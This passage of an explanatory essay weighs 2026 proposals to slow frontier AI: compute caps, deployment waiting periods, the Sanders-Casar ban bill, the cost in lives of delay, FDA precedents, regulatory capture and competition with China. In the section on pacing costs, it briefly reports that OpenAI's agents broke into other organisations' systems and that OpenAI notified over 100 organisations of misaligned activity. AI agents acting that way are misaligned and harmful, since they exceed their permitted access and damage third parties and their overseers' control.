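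Lifland and colleagues think the ideal would be a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would enforce. That would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but it needs a reliable way to measure risk. Their example limit of less than 1% existential risk per month would also be very permissive, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

A cap on research computing would slow companies immediately, whereas a waiting period before deployment would have more effect as AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap but would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

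### The Sanders and Casar bill

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September goes much further. It would stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, an advanced system would need federal approval before deployment. Superintelligence would remain illegal. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

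The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers use the word for something far beyond human ability. A court could read the sponsors' definition as covering systems already on sale, in which case the limit on future development would also force companies to withdraw those systems from sale.

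Some AI company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill faced long odds in Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree on even weaker rules.

### Ninety days and 15.3 million deaths

The best-known version of the moral argument against slowing AI is in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". Supporters of pacing can't dismiss the premise that AI could save lives. Amodei, who is one of them, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that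 became curable a few years later.

If a 90-day wait cost the lives of all the 170,000 or so people who die each day, the total would be

170,000 × 90 = 15.3 million

That requires two assumptions. AI would have to end all death as soon as it arrived, and the wait would have to delay every one of its benefits by the full 90 days. If AI would prevent a share p of deaths, and its benefits arrive t days late, the loss is 170,000 × t × p:

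| Delay to the benefits | AI prevents every death | Half | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 7.65 million | 1.53 million | 153,000 |
| 30 days | 5.1 million | 2.55 million | 510,000 | 51,000 |
| 3 days | 510,000 | 255,000 | 51,000 | 5,100 |

The share p is bound to be below 100%, at least at first. Some people die in wars and accidents, and others die of malaria or tuberculosis because they can't get existing medicines.

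The delay t depends on what has to wait. Under Amodei's proposal, a medical laboratory could start using a new model at once, and only later models would arrive late. Even those might not delay a treatment, because if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, a drug that is ready for testing slightly later may reach patients on the same day. But slow adoption alone does not reduce the loss. If a treatment takes ten years to spread and the whole process starts 90 days late, everyone who would have received it gets it 90 days late.

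The delay can also be longer than 90 days, because the wait applies to every new model. At the top of Lifland's range, nearly all white-collar work is automated five months late. If medical benefits were delayed equally, the upper bound would be about 25.5 million deaths. For the one-year delay from a cap on research computing, the upper bound would be 62 million deaths. If AI prevented one death in ten, that figure would be 6.2 million.

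These losses are enormous, but so is the loss the wait is meant to prevent. With 8 billion people alive, 15.3 million deaths is the expected toll of a 0.19% chance of everyone dying. Even at the upper bound, a 90-day wait would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused among people alive now, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough. Bostrom's waiting rule compares the same two dangers, but in years of life.

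No one knows whether a 90-day wait would reduce the risk enough. If the risk is 10%, the wait would have to remove about a fiftieth of it to break even at the upper bound. If the risk is only 0.1%, even removing all of it would not be enough. Any reduction would also depend on companies using the 90 days for safety work.

A slower pace may also delay progress less than it seems to. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. If careful development avoids such setbacks, it could be almost as fast as racing. But one company's setbacks in a single year are weak evidence that this would happen.

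### Drug approval as a precedent

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has called for an AI approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's history offers evidence both for and against slowing frontier AI.

Thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe and never approved it. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, mostly because the manufacturer had given out samples. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked.

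The rules also kept good drugs from patients. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers and decide sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs which later turned out to be unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, the old reviews had been too slow, at least for drugs that had already been through years of trials.

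A careful approval process can also miss a danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

How strict drug approval should be depends on what patients stand to lose by waiting. The standard test for a new drug allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective one will pass. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the best threshold was around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2% for prostate cancer. Likewise, an AI system that designs treatments for dying patients may deserve different rules from one that writes advertisements, even if both carry the same risk.

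The FDA's user fees are an encouraging precedent for AI safety research. The FDA kept its review and made it faster by using the fees to hire more reviewers. Better tests and more evaluators could similarly shorten the delay a safety requirement causes.

The comparison fails in other ways. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and companies usually test it on hundreds or thousands of volunteers before millions of people use it. A dangerous AI system could harm people who never used it, possibly while its developer was still testing it. The FDA keeps an unapproved drug off the market but lets the company go on inventing the next one, whereas Amodei's waiting period lets a company sell its new model but not use it to build a better one.

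### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in an Ohio newspaper, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

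There are good reasons to suspect that a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from competition. If risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of the budget of a company with costs of $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up with costs of $100 million. A cap on research computing would also protect the leaders. If one company has four times as many chips as another, an equal percentage limit leaves it with four times as many for research. Customers usually have reason to worry when competitors agree to limit what they do, and in September the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

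Some features of the plans don't fit this charge well. A cartel cuts its sales to raise prices, while Larsen and Dean's plan would more than double the computing power that serves customers. Amodei's waiting period would most inconvenience whoever had the strongest model. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should still be liable for harm even if they comply with the regulations. A company looking for protection would normally ask for limits on state laws and for compliance to shield it from liability. Lawmakers could spare start-ups by applying the rules only to developers with enough computing power to build frontier models.

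Sacks had earlier argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay suggests he is partly right. But a careful company that stops alone may just lose its place to a less careful one, as in the race model. Companies that slow down together could also break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

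The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing as an objection to who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing is dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. To follow that advice, a regulator would need its own experts and budget. Embedding evaluators in companies does not guarantee their independence. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but government examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

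### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, a Chinese company might build superhuman AI first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The world would then face the same danger a little later, and an authoritarian government would gain a powerful technology. Amodei cites this as one reason for rejecting a pause.

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, takes the safety case for slowing AI development as given and asks whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China. He argues that its main advantage is computing power, where it leads by about nine to one, rather than research, where it leads by only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack thinks this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast.

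That advantage is roughly large enough for the American company to follow Larsen and Dean's plan without falling behind. Suppose both companies put 64% of their computing power into capability research, and then the American one cuts its share to 19%. It would still have about as much research computing as its rival (3.5 × 19/64 ≈ 1.04), so the plan would use up its advantage in research speed. Under a 15% cap, it would have 18% less than its rival and would slowly lose ground.

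The United States would keep its advantage in deployment. If China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, it has half a unit left to run AI systems. The United States, with nine units, could match China's research and have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each matched China's entire research effort, the United States would still have 14 times as much left. These figures depend on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips.

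A lead in AI research is worth little if a rival can copy the resulting models. China could steal a model's internal parameters, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Parrack thinks slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy, so slowing development in the United States would slow China too.

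These replies work for a waiting period of a few months or a cap of about a year, but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, because the American lead is far shorter than that. He accepts this, and says that if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Any agreement would need checks that both governments trusted, which is another use for research on verification. The two governments have made a small start by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

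### Limits that outlast their reason

A temporary limit can become permanent because officials get more blame for visible disasters than for benefits that never arrive. If a catastrophe followed an agency's decision to relax its rules, everyone would hear about it, but patients would not know that they lacked a cure because of a slower pace. The Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled the airlines for four decades when Congress began to remove that control in 1978.

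The 2026 proposals differ in how exposed they are to this problem. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would last until the new agency had written its rules. Their summary gives no deadline, so a slow or underfunded agency could prolong the pause for years. Amodei's waiting period would end automatically for each model, but he would let an agency extend it substantially. A cap on research computing is easier to adjust, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want the government to measure AI capabilities regularly and change the limits to match.

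Congress could also make a limit expire unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Its defenders would then have to show what safety research had achieved in the meantime and what still needed more time. But the limit could lapse just as a more dangerous model was ready. If a 15% cap ended overnight, a company could go back to spending 64% of its computing power on capability research. Raising the cap by a few percentage points at a time would avoid such a jump.
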